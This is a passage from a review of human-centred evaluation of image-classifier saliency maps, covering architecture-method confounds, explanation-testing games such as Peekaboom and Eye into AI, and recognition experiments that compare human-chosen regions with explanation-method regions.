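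A single method can also lower the correlation. Method rankings based on the published scores have a correlation of about 0.5 between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and about 0.7 without Grad-CAM++. The brightest point in the Grad-CAM++ map fell inside the box in 97 percent of images on ResNet-50, but only 49 percent on ViT-B/16. This variant of Grad-CAM computes its weights from a ratio of higher derivatives. According to Nishankar and colleagues, global attention makes the terms in the denominator cancel, so the method divides by a number close to zero. Most methods therefore keep roughly the same order on these two networks, but a few fail badly on particular architectures.

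### Maps that barely depend on training

Part of a map can come from the architecture and the photograph alone. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of Inception v3, the outline of a junco, a small bird, remained visible in the integrated-gradients map. With a black baseline, integrated gradients for such a network is roughly the photograph multiplied by noise, which leaves the bird recognisable.

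Convolution also produces edges without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single three-by-three filter $w$, whose output is the sum of all positive filter responses:

$$\ell(x)=\sum_{u}\mathrm{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{u}\big),\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{u}}=\sum_{d}a_{u+d}\,w_{d}.$$

Here $u$ is a position in the image, $d$ ranges over the offsets of the filter's nine cells from its centre, and $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU unit is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area such as clear sky, neighbouring units are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Where the sky meets a wing, some units switch on or off and the gradient changes, so the map traces the wing even if the filter's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that something similar happens in deep networks.

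People like maps that follow visible borders, so a convolutional network's gradient map might match human data better than a transformer's simply because convolution emphasises edges. Computing the same map for an untrained copy of each network would show how much of the agreement was there before training.

### Separating the network from the method

A difference between two maps can come from the networks, the explanation method, a poor fit between a method and one of the networks, or the luck of a particular training run. The problem carries over to comparisons with people. Let $Y_{ams}$ be the average agreement with human data for architecture $a$, method $m$ and training run $s$. A standard way to split it up is

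$$Y_{ams}=\mu+\alpha_a+\beta_m+(\alpha\beta)_{am}+\gamma_{s(a)}+\varepsilon_{ams}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_a$ is the effect of the architecture, $\beta_m$ is the effect of the method, and $\gamma_{s(a)}$ is the effect of the training run. The interaction $(\alpha\beta)_{am}$ is the effect specific to one method on one architecture, and $\varepsilon_{ams}$ is the remainder. A study that uses only Grad-CAM cannot separate $\alpha_a$ from $(\alpha\beta)_{am}$, and a study with one trained copy of each network cannot separate $\alpha_a$ from $\gamma_{s(a)}$.

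Invented numbers show what can go wrong:

| | Grad-CAM | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Transformer | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The convolutional network looks more humanlike by 0.20 under Grad-CAM alone, but the two networks look the same under the gradient alone. Even the Grad-CAM result is weak if retraining the convolutional network typically changes its score by 0.15.

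The remedy is a crossed design, in which researchers apply every method to every network and train each architecture several times from scratch. The networks should have similar size, training data and accuracy. Methods that use random sampling, such as LIME and SmoothGrad, need repeated runs on the same network. Shrinking all maps to the coarsest grid would show how much of the disagreement is due to resolution.

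But crossing methods with architectures would not by itself explain an interaction. In the invented table, Grad-CAM maps might be inaccurate for the transformer, or the gradient might be too noisy to show a real difference between the networks. Telling these possibilities apart requires a faithfulness test for each combination, such as the patch deletion that Hesse and colleagues used, and an untrained copy of each architecture as a baseline.

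Computing the maps for such a study would take a manageable amount of time. For 1,000 images and 20 networks (four architectures, each trained five times), Grad-CAM would need about nine minutes and occlusion about 61 hours at the average speeds that Nishankar and colleagues measured. Training the networks would probably take most of the compute.

The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues comes closest, since it applies most of its methods to all eight networks. But it uses one pretrained copy of each network, and the networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

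Some methods also cannot be applied to every architecture. Attention rollout requires a classification token and its attention weights, so of the eight networks it works only on ViT-B/16. A study that compares rollout maps of a transformer with Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet changes both the network and the method, so collecting more human data cannot show which one caused a difference in agreement.

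## Games that test explanations on players

Guessing tests need many participants, all making an effort. A game with a purpose handles both problems through its rules, because players have to produce the data the researchers want in order to score highly.

### How Peekaboom rewards honest play

In the ESP Game, which von Ahn describes in *Games with a Purpose* (2006), two strangers see the same picture and score points when both type the same word. They can't communicate, so their best strategy is to type a word for something in the picture, and the word they agree on is usually a good label for the picture.

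Such labels don't show where things are in the picture. *Peekaboom* (von Ahn, Liu and Blum, 2006) collects locations by giving its two players different roles. Boom sees an image and a word, such as "cow", while Peek sees a blank screen. Each time Boom clicks, a circle of the image with a radius of 20 pixels appears on Peek's screen. Peek types guesses at the word, which Boom can mark as hot or cold. A correct guess earns both players 50 points, and they swap roles for the next picture.

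If a picture contains a car and a dog and the word is "dog", uncovering the car would only mislead Peek. Over many games, the uncovered areas therefore show which part of the image people need to guess the word. The 50 points don't depend on how much Boom uncovers, but Boom has a reason to uncover little because a session lasts four minutes and every wasted click leaves less time for the next picture.

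Two friends playing Peekaboom together could still ruin the data by telling each other the words over the phone. The server therefore matched waiting players at random every ten seconds and kept apart players with similar internet addresses. It also inserted images with known answers, and von Ahn and colleagues discarded all data from players who kept failing on them. They reasoned that this would catch automated players too, since a program would have to recognise objects to play the game. Computers can now do that, so a game today would need another defence against automated players.

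In August 2005, 14,153 people played Peekaboom and completed 1,122,998 successful rounds. For 50 images, von Ahn and colleagues drew boxes around the areas that at least two players had uncovered and compared them with boxes drawn by volunteers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.754 and the lowest was 0.552. All 50 images had a single object that matched the word, which is the easiest case, but the result shows that people who are only trying to win can locate objects well.

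### Early proposals for explanations

Clicktionary and ClickMe later used similar roles to collect human importance maps. *Getting Playful with Explainable AI* (Fulton et al., 2020) instead proposes using games to test explanations. It notes that few explanation methods had more than anecdotal evidence behind them, and outlines a multiplayer game about image-recognition networks, meant to show how people select and interpret explanations.

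In *EXP-Crowd*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) designed a platform where researchers would set up games and teach the players about machine learning. In their trial game, one player knows only a category, such as "animal", and asks yes-or-no questions. The other sees a picture of, say, a zebra, answers the questions, and outlines each correctly guessed feature in the picture.

The player asking the questions never sees the picture, so their questions aren't limited to what it shows. Tocchetti and colleagues tested this with 30 people, using pictures of a parrot and of a crocodile with only its head in the frame. People who described the crocodile picture named an average of 1.33 physical features outside the frame, compared with 2 per match when players asked about physical features. With only six people in one group and six matches in the other, the difference could easily be due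 to chance. The outlines record what people know about crocodiles, and researchers could lay them over a saliency map, but Tocchetti and colleagues had not yet done so for any network.

### An explanation method in Boom's role

Lu and colleagues replaced the human Boom with a saliency map in 2021. They computed maps for ResNet50 with Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, and added a random pixel ranking as a baseline. A worker first saw the 5 percent of pixels that the map ranked highest, then chose from the correct label, several wrong labels and "I don't know". After a wrong answer or "I don't know", more pixels appeared in order of importance, and the worker tried again.

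The images came from 30 classes of food (Food101) and 95 classes of animals (Animal95), with ten images per class. Each image had five rankings, which made 6,250 combinations of image and ranking. Ten workers judged each combination, for a total of 62,500 rounds. About 3,200 workers took part through two crowdsourcing sites, earning half a dollar or 40 yen for 20 rounds.

For each method $k$, Lu and colleagues plotted the workers' accuracy $a_i^k$ against the exposure rate $r_i$, the share of pixels visible at step $i$. They then added up the area under the curve in trapezoids:

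$$\mathrm{AUC}^k=\sum_{i=2}^{n}\tfrac12\,(r_i-r_{i-1})\,(a_i^k+a_{i-1}^k),\qquad r_1=0,\quad r_n=1.$$

Suppose accuracy is 0 on a blank screen, 0.5 at 10 percent exposure, 0.8 at 50 percent and 1 for the full image. The three trapezoids under the curve have areas of 0.025, 0.26 and 0.45, for a total of 0.735. If workers count as correct at every exposure after their first correct answer, the total area is roughly one minus the average exposure they needed. A score of 0.639 would then mean that workers needed about 36 percent of the pixels on average.

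Half of the possible area lies above 50 percent exposure, where every method shows most of the picture. The first 10 percent of pixels, which a map ranks as most important, can add at most 0.1 to the area.

Workers were also paid the same whether they recognised the object early or late, so the scoring, unlike Peekaboom's, did not reward honest play. A worker in a hurry could click through the labels until one was right. With five labels and no repeated guesses, doing this at exposures of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 percent would give an average score of 0.87 for any map, including a random one. The random ranking scored 0.334 on food and 0.354 on animals, so most workers evidently did not click through the labels this way.

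| Method | People, food | People, animals | Keep and evaluate | Keep and retrain | Remove and retrain | Remove and evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.752 | 0.669 | 0.667 | 0.211 | 0.159 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.696 | 0.340 | 0.494 | 0.140 | 0.060 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.592 | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.258 | 0.072 |
| Plain gradient | 0.396 | 0.608 | 0.316 | 0.570 | 0.346 | 0.087 |
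| Random | 0.334 | 0.354 | 0.136 | 0.340 | 0.366 | 0.140 |

The four columns on the right give results from automated tests on the food images, with a classifier in place of the workers. Higher scores are better on the two "keep" tests but worse on the two "remove" tests, because deleting important pixels should make the classifier perform worse.

Grad-CAM clearly scored highest with people on both datasets. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient ranked in opposite orders on food and animals, so the results don't favour either. The ranking needed surprisingly few workers. An average of 0.3 judgements per combination, instead of ten, takes about 450 rounds, which 23 workers could complete. With that many judgements, Grad-CAM still scored 0.647 on food, compared with 0.492 for guided backpropagation and 0.337 for the random ranking.

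### Which automated test tracked people best

The two "evaluate" tests are ordinary deletion tests on the existing network. "Keep and evaluate" deletes the lowest-ranked pixels from the test images, and "remove and evaluate" deletes the highest-ranked ones. The two "retrain" tests make the same deletions in the training images, train a new network on the altered images, and test it on intact ones.

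Lu and colleagues compared the rankings at each exposure rate and found that "keep and evaluate" was consistently close to people's ranking, while "remove and evaluate" was the furthest from it. The overall scores show a similar pattern, although the margin at the top is small. Spearman correlations between the people's ranking of the five rows and each test's ranking come out as follows:

| Automated test | Food | Animals |
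|---|---|---|
| Keep and evaluate | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Remove and retrain | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Keep and retrain | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Remove and evaluate | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Because only five rows are ranked, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the rank correlation by 0.1. "Keep and evaluate" therefore beats "remove and retrain" by only one such swap, on one dataset. The poor result for "remove and evaluate" is much clearer.

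It also has an odd cause. On food, deleting the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest did less damage to ResNet50's accuracy than deleting random pixels (0.159 against 0.140). Random deletion puts small holes all over the picture, which may themselves confuse the network, whereas deleting Grad-CAM's pixels leaves one big hole in an otherwise normal photograph. Lu and colleagues compare heavy random deletion to adding white noise.

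The same difference in shape probably helps Grad-CAM under "keep and evaluate", where the network receives an intact patch instead of scattered dots. People also do better with an intact patch. The test's results may match human results so well partly because people and ResNet50 both struggle with scattered pixels, which has little to do with how good the explanations are.

Lu and colleagues treat the human results as ground truth for judging the automated tests. That makes sense if the aim is to predict which maps help people recognise an object. But the workers' guesses don't measure faithfulness, so an automated test that disagrees with them may be measuring something else.

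### Connected patches and traced outlines

Lu and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM did best because it highlights connected regions. On ResNet50, its maps have only 7 by 7 cells before enlargement, so the highest-ranked pixels mostly lie next to each other.

Five percent of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image would fill a square of about 50 by 50 pixels. If only that square is visible, 98 percent of its pixels have a visible neighbour on their right, compared with about 5 percent when the same number of visible pixels are scattered at random. The square can show a whole eye or the texture of a crust, but the scattered pixels show only a few colours.

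This would help people guess correctly regardless of what the network had used. A connected patch on a dog's face makes "dog" easy to guess even if the network relied on the collar. The random baseline can't rule this out, because its pixels are both arbitrarily placed and scattered, unlike Grad-CAM's. The gap of 0.305 on food combines both effects.

Guided backpropagation gives a stronger reason for caution, because it ranked second with human players on both datasets, ahead of the plain gradient, even though it failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. A method can evidently do well at this game without showing what the network has learned.

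Guided backpropagation may do well because it marks edges, so the visible pixels trace the object's outline and players could recognise it without seeing much of what is inside. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (Dawoud, Samek and colleagues, 2023) points out a similar problem in Clicktionary, where the shape of the uncovered bubbles could reveal the object. An outline should help more with a giraffe than with a bowl of soup. Consistent with this, guided backpropagation trailed Grad-CAM by 0.056 on animals and by 0.170 on food. But the two sets of images differ in other ways, and people found the animals easier in general.

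### Eye into AI

In *Eye into AI*, Morrison, Jain and colleagues (2023) built a game with a scoring system and addressed some of these problems. They compared Grad-CAM, LIME and feature visualisation on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network. Feature visualisation generates a synthetic picture that strongly activates one feature of the network, so unlike a saliency map, it doesn't mark any part of the photograph.

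Each piece of a Grad-CAM explanation was a tenth of the photograph's pixels, uncovered in order from the top 10 percent down. Each piece of a LIME explanation was one superpixel covering about a tenth of the photograph. For feature visualisation, each piece was one synthetic picture.

Players had two roles. As explainers, they saw a photograph and ten pieces in random order: the five the method ranked highest and the five it ranked lowest. They picked four as hints for a future player and put them in order. As guessers, they saw one piece at first and another every ten seconds, up to four, and could type as many guesses as they liked. They earned more points for needing fewer pieces. If they hadn't guessed the object after seeing all four, they got its category as a hint and then a multiple-choice question, for fewer points.

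Morrison and colleagues recruited 50 players through a crowdsourcing site. Each player played three games, one per method, and players in the top half by score received an extra dollar. The games used 39 photographs, each showing a single, unambiguous object that GoogLeNet had classified correctly.

Free guessing is less of a problem here than in a multiple-choice task, because a player has to think of the word "train" before typing it. Explainers had weaker incentives because the multiplayer version did not exist yet. No guesser received their hints, so a careless selection could not lower another player's score.

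### What explainers chose

Five of the ten pieces were top-ranked, so an explainer choosing at random would pick top-ranked pieces 50 percent of the time. Explainers picked them 86 percent of the time with Grad-CAM, 68.5 percent with LIME and 59 percent with feature visualisation. Morrison and colleagues found that this preference was statistically significant for all three methods.

This is a fairly easy test for Grad-CAM. The five pieces it ranks lowest make up half of the photograph, and in a picture of one object that half is usually background. An explainer who picks the pieces with some parrot in them will therefore agree with Grad-CAM most of the time. A centre-bias baseline might also do well, but the explainer round did not include one. The 86 percent shows that Grad-CAM's maps mostly landed on the object, but not that people and GoogLeNet rely on the same parts of the parrot.

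Explainers also knew the answer when they chose, which makes it much easier to see how a strange picture relates to the word. With feature visualisation, they could tell the better pieces from the worse ones slightly more often than chance, but only 10 of the 50 guessers found the right word after seeing up to four top-ranked pieces. One player complained that the pictures for "strawberry" looked like colourful paintings of animals.

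### What guessers recognised

After one piece, 27 of 50 players (54 percent) guessed correctly with Grad-CAM and 18 of 50 (36 percent) with LIME. Morrison and colleagues report this difference as significant (adjusted p = 0.03). However, a simple 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, treating the groups as independent, runs from about −1 to 37 percentage points, so the evidence that Grad-CAM is better at this stage is weak. Over all four pieces, the difference was not significant (p = 0.26).

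Connectedness cannot easily explain a difference that appears after one piece, because a single superpixel is a connected region. The content of the piece may matter more. A superpixel tends to contain one colour or texture, such as a stretch of a train's grey side. Grad-CAM's patch doesn't follow visible borders, so it can include a window, a wheel and part of the track. In one of Morrison and colleagues' examples, a player who sees LIME's pieces of a train guesses "boat", "house" and "school" before getting it right. This disadvantage comes from LIME's segmentation step and has nothing to do with what GoogLeNet used to classify the image.

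Each method also had a random baseline, which Lu and colleagues' study lacked. For LIME, players saw randomly chosen superpixels of the same photograph. For Grad-CAM, Morrison and colleagues laid the map of a different photograph, such as one of a bell pepper, over the parrot. This gave the usual soft patches, but in places unrelated to the parrot. For feature visualisation, they picked features at random from one layer of the network, leaving out those that ranked highest and lowest for the photograph.

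With one piece, 8 percent of players guessed correctly from the Grad-CAM baseline and 6 percent from the LIME baseline. Accuracy was 46 percentage points higher with Grad-CAM itself and 30 points higher with LIME. A connected patch in an arbitrary place is not enough for most players to guess correctly, so the location of the Grad-CAM patch matters a great deal.

But subtracting the baseline does not remove every advantage of a connected patch. If the patch lands on empty grass, its shape can't help players, and the baseline stays close to zero. The same shape may help a lot when the patch lands on the parrot. Testing this requires patches placed on the object independently of the network's map.

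The baseline also looks better as more of the photograph appears. Over four pieces, the borrowed Grad-CAM maps did not differ significantly from LIME's real explanations (p = 0.25). By then, players could see about 40 percent of the photograph in large patches. With 50 players, this doesn't prove that the two are equally good, but it is hard to credit LIME's score to its explanations when patches from a bell pepper's map may do about as well.

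### Why neither study shows an effect of architecture

ResNet50 and GoogLeNet are both convolutional networks, and each study used only one of them, so neither study tested how model architecture affects the scores. Comparing Grad-CAM's scores across the two studies wouldn't show this either, because the studies used different photographs and answer formats and showed different amounts of each image.

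Grad-CAM's success might also be specific to networks of this kind. On EfficientViT, the brightest point of Grad-CAM's map often misses the object, so many players would see background first, and Grad-CAM could easily lose to the gradient. Morrison and colleagues say the network and the method might interact, and they suggest playing the game with other architectures.

Using only photographs that GoogLeNet classified correctly also limits the results. When the network correctly labels a parrot, a player can succeed by recognising the bird without understanding the network. If the network had labelled it a toucan, a map that explained the mistake well might lead players to say "toucan", while a player who still said "parrot" would have learned nothing about the network. Morrison and colleagues therefore recommend adding misclassified images and telling guessers to name the class that the network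 predicted.

### Later games

In *Interpretable Network Visualizations*, Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024) used a guessing game called Deep Reveal to name a network's features. They trained VGG-16 on ten classes of photographs and chose 50 images that it classified correctly. In each of the last nine convolutional layers, they grouped feature maps that responded to the same region and merged each group into a single map, which gave them 1,954 maps to name.

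The 210 players, mostly computer engineering students, saw only the highlighted part of an image and guessed its class from a list. They could uncover more of the image up to five times, losing points each time. After guessing, they typed the features that had helped them. Players uncovered less when the map had a larger weight in VGG-16's decision. This suggests that regions with more influence on the network's decision were also easier for people to recognise, although the effect was small and the game used only images that VGG-16 classified correctly.

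Deep Reveal also shows how a game's incentives can distort its data. One map for a photograph of a church responded mainly to the sky, but the players' labels for it included "steeple" and "cross". The players were trying to identify the picture as a church, and the sky didn't help them do that. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Other recent projects use play or interaction mainly to teach. *Gamifying XAI* (2024) tested a narrative game, powered by a language model, that guides people without technical training through visualisations of a network. Some of its ten participants used a version without the narrative. *Designing Learning Experiences to Teach About Human-Centered XAI* describes a classroom tool in which students colour the parts of a Doberman photograph they consider important, then compare their drawing with a network's map. Students can also explore maps from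 different architectures, but the tool doesn't keep score.

Players are harder to recruit for specialist images, because few people can recognise pneumonia in an X-ray. A radiologist's time also costs much more than half a dollar for 20 rounds. Evaluating explanations is tedious and repetitive, so Warsinsky, Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues reviewed 22 studies and interviewed seven specialists to work out how games could motivate domain experts to do it.

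### A game that could compare architectures

None of these games varies the architecture while holding the method and the images fixed. A game that did so could keep most of Eye into AI's guesser round, but it would need to test every combination of architecture, method and training run on the same photographs. No player should see the same photograph twice, because someone who has already recognised its subject will recognise it again from a tiny part of the image.

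The designers could remove differences in resolution by shrinking every map to the same 7 by 7 grid and uncovering one cell, about 2 percent of the photograph, at a time. The pieces would then have the same size and shape for all networks, though they might still be next to each other for one map and scattered for another.

Two controls would deal with that. In the first, players would see the same pattern of cells flipped from left to right. The flipped pattern is as connected as the original and as close to the centre, so any advantage of the original must come from its position in that photograph. In the second, players would see the pattern moved to a random place on the object. If the network's real map does no better than that, it marks the object but not the parts of it that are especially easy to recognise.

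Guessers should choose from a fixed list of labels and name the network's prediction, and the photographs should include some that the network got wrong. A multiple-choice list needs a penalty for wrong answers. With $q$ labels, a reward of $g$ points for a correct answer and a penalty of $p$ points for a wrong one, a blind guess earns on average

$$\frac{1}{q}\,g-\frac{q-1}{q}\,p ,$$

which is zero when $p=g/(q-1)$. With four labels and 90 points at stake, a penalty of 30 points makes blind guessing worthless. The reward would fall with each new cell, and the penalty would fall with it.

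The main effect to detect is the interaction between architecture and method. If about half of the players guess correctly at some fixed exposure, detecting an interaction of 10 percentage points with 80 percent power takes around 800 rounds per combination. Four architectures and four methods make 16 combinations, or 12,800 rounds, and including both controls for each combination brings the total to 38,400. Differences between photographs, players and training runs would raise that number somewhat, but Lu and colleagues collected 62,500 rounds on a single network.

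## Recognition experiments with image regions chosen by people and by explanation methods

The games that tested explanation methods compared them with each other and with random regions, but not with regions chosen by people other than the players. Some controlled experiments include such regions, which provide a human benchmark for each method's score.

### Lighthouses, offices and deserts

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of image region generated by people with regions from two explanation methods. They used 60 photographs from Places365, a large collection of scenes. Twenty showed an object in its surroundings (a lighthouse or a windmill), twenty an indoor scene (an office or a dining room) and twenty a landscape (a desert or a wheat field).

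The human regions came from 25 people in an earlier study. For the gaze segments, participants were told to look deliberately at the relevant areas while they classified each photograph, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Müller and colleagues combined the recordings into a fixation map that gave longer fixations more weight. For the drawing segments, participants drew a polygon around the area they considered most relevant, and Müller and colleagues added up the polygons. The other segments came from Grad-CAM and XRAI maps of a ResNet-152 trained on Places365. Each segment showed the highest-scoring 5 percent of the photograph, and a black mask covered the rest.

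In each trial, a new participant read a word such as "desert" for one second, saw one segment, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. In the first experiment, with 24 participants, a wrong word could come from any of the other five classes. People could therefore reject "desert" for a dark square without knowing that the square was a computer monitor. The second experiment, with 24 other participants, made this harder by using only the most similar class as the wrong word, so a desert segment followed either "desert" or "wheat field". Its error rates and response times were:

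| Segments | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0%, 900 ms | 6.2%, 1,026 ms | 12.9%, 1,014 ms |
| Drawing | 4.2%, 828 ms | 9.0%, 995 ms | 10.4%, 947 ms |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0%, 1,059 ms | 6.0%, 976 ms | 15.0%, 1,002 ms |
| XRAI | 7.5%, 947 ms | 16.2%, 1,292 ms | 19.4%, 1,088 ms |

Guessing would give an error rate of 50 percent, so even the worst segments helped a good deal. Grad-CAM was as good as the human segments for indoor scenes but clearly worse for objects. XRAI was close to the human segments for objects but much worse for indoor scenes. Averaged over all the photographs, the two methods' error rates of 12.0 and 14.4 percent did not differ significantly, so the average hides how much each method's performance depended on the type of photograph. The first experiment gave a similar pattern, except that XRAI also did worse than the human segments for objects.

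Müller and colleagues looked at the segments to find out why. Grad-CAM often showed the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and hid the top, which is a serious mistake when the top distinguishes the two. In indoor scenes, it tended to pick the dishes on a dining table, while XRAI picked uniform areas with clear edges, such as chair seats, table legs and dark monitors. Grad-CAM might have done better with other objects. Practice could also have affected the results, because everyone saw four segments of each photograph, and those of a lighthouse were more alike than those of an office.

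After the recognition task, 32 of the participants rated how well each segment depicted its class, on a scale from 1 to 10. For objects, drawing segments averaged 9.7, gaze 9.4, XRAI 8.6 and Grad-CAM 6.7. For indoor images, XRAI averaged only 4.5, while the other three averaged between 6.8 and 7.2. The ratings showed the same differences between methods as the recognition errors, and did so more consistently from image to image. They reflected differences between image types less well. Participants rated landscape segments about as highly as indoor ones (6.7 and 6.4), although they had made more errors with landscapes (14.4 percent against 9.4). The raters knew the correct class, which may have made a patch of sand, for example, look more like a desert than it had during the recognition task.

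### The network's results on the same segments

Müller and colleagues also gave all 240 segments to the ResNet-152 that Grad-CAM and XRAI were explaining. For each kind of segment, the table shows how many of the 20 photographs had the correct class among the network's top five predictions.

| Segments | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Drawing | 16 | 0 | 3 |
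| Grad-CAM | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| XRAI | 10 | 0 | 0 |

People and ResNet-152 largely agreed on segments chosen by explanation methods. Both recognized objects better with XRAI and landscapes better with Grad-CAM. The evidence for this agreement is weak because it rests on ten photographs against six for objects and three against none for landscapes. Indoor scenes add no evidence because the network failed on all of them.

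People recognised objects about equally well from segments based on human gaze and human drawings, but ResNet-152 recognised 16 objects from the drawing segments and only 7 from the gaze segments. It also did better with the drawing segments than with segments from either explanation of its own decisions.

The network had the harder task, since it chose among 365 classes while people only had to check one word, but this doesn't explain why gaze segments were a problem only for the network. Müller and colleagues suspect that the segments' appearance was the cause. A gaze segment can consist of several separate blobs with sharp edges on a black background. People can ignore this, but it may disturb a network trained on whole photographs. Using soft-edged segments would test this explanation. One reason to doubt it is that the blobs were most scattered in indoor scenes and landscapes, while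 nearly all of the measured gap comes from objects.

Segment size also affects the network's results. When Müller and colleagues enlarged the indoor segments, the network did best with XRAI from about 25 percent of the photograph, although people had done worst with XRAI at 5 percent. With XRAI segments above 30 percent, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions about nine times out of ten. For objects, the network's results mostly got worse or stayed low as the segments grew. They did not show the larger segments to people, and for gaze they often couldn't have, because only 5 of the 20 object photographs had gaze data covering even 10 percent of the image.

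### Similar usefulness with little overlap

Dawoud and colleagues uncovered each image gradually instead of showing regions of a fixed size. They used 102 photographs from 17 classes, including horses, school buses and airliners. The human benchmark came from ClickMe, a game in which people mark the informative parts of a photograph with the mouse. For the explanations, the researchers applied occlusion and relevance propagation to ResNet-50. They also used ProtoPNet, a network built on ResNet-50 that compares parts of an image with learned prototypes, and took the map for the best-matching prototype.

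Each round started with an almost black image. Pixels appeared in 15 steps, four seconds apart, starting with the highest-ranked. ClickMe doesn't record the order in which people marked a photograph, so Dawoud and colleagues showed the pixels with the most marks first. Participants could type a class name at any time and try again after a mistake. The 76 people who registered completed 3,836 rounds.

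| Regions | Rounds with correct answer | Average pixels shown | Average guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClickMe (people) | 81% | 3,007 | 1.63 |
| Relevance propagation | 84% | 3,332 | 1.49 |
| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 | 1.49 |
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 | 1.55 |

Relevance propagation did about as well as the human maps, and occlusion did somewhat worse. ProtoPNet scored high partly because its maps could uncover a sixth of the image, whereas occlusion and relevance propagation stopped at 10 percent, or at the size of the ClickMe region if that was larger. The ClickMe regions covered only what people had marked, sometimes well below 10 percent of the image. This put the human maps at a disadvantage, so relevance propagation's three-point lead doesn't show that it chooses better regions than people do. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) keeps the visible area equal across methods in a naming test with 43 participants,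 but all four of its masks come from explanation methods.

The maps were similarly useful but had little in common. The rank correlation between relevance propagation and ClickMe was almost always positive but rarely strong. For occlusion and ProtoPNet, the correlations were near zero or slightly negative for many photographs.

Both findings can be true because most photographs contain more than one good clue. Suppose the ClickMe map covers a horse's head and the occlusion map covers its legs. The maps don't overlap, but either region is enough to recognise a horse. The choice of classes also matters, because telling a horse from a school bus takes much less visual information than telling it from a donkey. Even maps that both cover the head can correlate weakly if one ranks the ears first and the other the muzzle.

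The results for individual photographs fit this account. People needed the fewest pixels with the ClickMe map for 43 photographs, with occlusion for 29, with relevance propagation for 16 and with ProtoPNet for 14. Without a random baseline, it is unclear how much the choice of region mattered for the easiest images, such as the school bus, which people might recognize from almost any piece of its yellow bodywork.

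An earlier pilot study, *Minimalistic Explanations* (Schuessler and Weiß, 2019), found that people and LIME select different regions. Schuessler and Weiß photographed seven everyday objects. Volunteers labelled the photographs and marked the regions that had determined their labels, and LIME marked the regions that had determined Inception v3's labels. Schuessler and Weiß made paper cutouts of the resulting 14 explanations. Twenty people took part, and 15 returned their questionnaires. They named the object correctly in 75.64 percent of cases when the explanation belonged to a correct label and in 18.52 percent when it belonged to a wrong one.

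Schuessler and Weiß report no significant difference in recognition between human and LIME cut-outs, and the percentages above do not compare the two. Participants could hardly tell human cut-outs from LIME's when they saw one at a time (57 percent correct), but they did much better when they saw both with the original photograph (83 percent). They also said they would trust the classifier more with the human cut-outs, giving an average rating of 3.83, compared with 2.99 for LIME's. The paper's abstract reports this difference as 79 percent, but the averages differ by only 28 percent. The 79 percent figure matches the difference between correct and incorrect labels (3.89 and 2.17).

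Some volunteers in the pilot circled overlapping regions because the arrangement of the parts had mattered to them, which a cut-out can't show. People can also choose poorly. Müller and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2019) in which people ranked 50 pieces of a scene by relevance, putting the pieces of the main object first and neglecting its surroundings. A new group then needed fewer pieces to name the scene when the order came from an explanation method than when it came from people. Regions chosen by people are therefore a useful benchmark, but explanation methods can do better.

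### Sufficient for a person and used by the model

Recognition experiments measure $h(x_U)$, the share of people who recognise the object in an image $x_U$ where only region $U$ is visible. A high $h(x_U)$ means that the region is sufficient for people. Occlusion tests whether the model used the region by hiding it in the whole image and measuring the drop in score, $O(U)$. A region can have a high $h(x_U)$ and an $O(U)$ of zero. For example, people would recognise an aeroplane shown without its background, but hiding the aeroplane would not lower the score of a classifier that recognises only the sky behind it.

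ResNet-152 recognised 16 objects from drawings, which shows that the drawn regions are often sufficient for the network when it sees nothing else. It may rely on something different when it sees the whole photograph. The drawings can't show the network's reasoning in any case, because the people who made them were explaining their own choices.

Showing only the top of a map can also hide the evidence that matters most to someone checking a network. Dawoud and colleagues point out that a limit of 10 to 15 percent may conceal "Clever Hans" behaviour, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. A network shows this behaviour when it relies on an accidental feature of the training images. If that feature ranks just below the cut-off, participants never see it.

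Guided backpropagation shows how much the two properties can differ. In *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021) computed maps for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and used them to darken the less important parts of 25 photographs. In three experiments with 3,600 people in total, participants saw a darkened photograph for a fifth of a second and picked the words that described it best. For all three methods tested, they did better when the photograph was darkened using its own map than when it was darkened using another photograph's map. They did best with guided backpropagation combined with SmoothGrad, ahead of Grad-CAM and Score-CAM.

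Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, so its success with people is weak evidence about what AlexNet had learned. It had also done worse than Grad-CAM in the experiment by Lu and colleagues. Blurring may explain the reversal. Langlois and colleagues blurred each method's maps by the amount that made them most similar to human data, which would turn a traced outline into a connected patch. Lu and colleagues showed the highest-ranked pixels without blurring.

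Langlois and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, giving networks photographs darkened according to human maps. The networks' answers stayed closer to their original ones when the map belonged to the photograph than when it belonged to another. This held for every kind of human map they tried, so people and networks can each use regions that matter to the other.

### Comparisons between architectures

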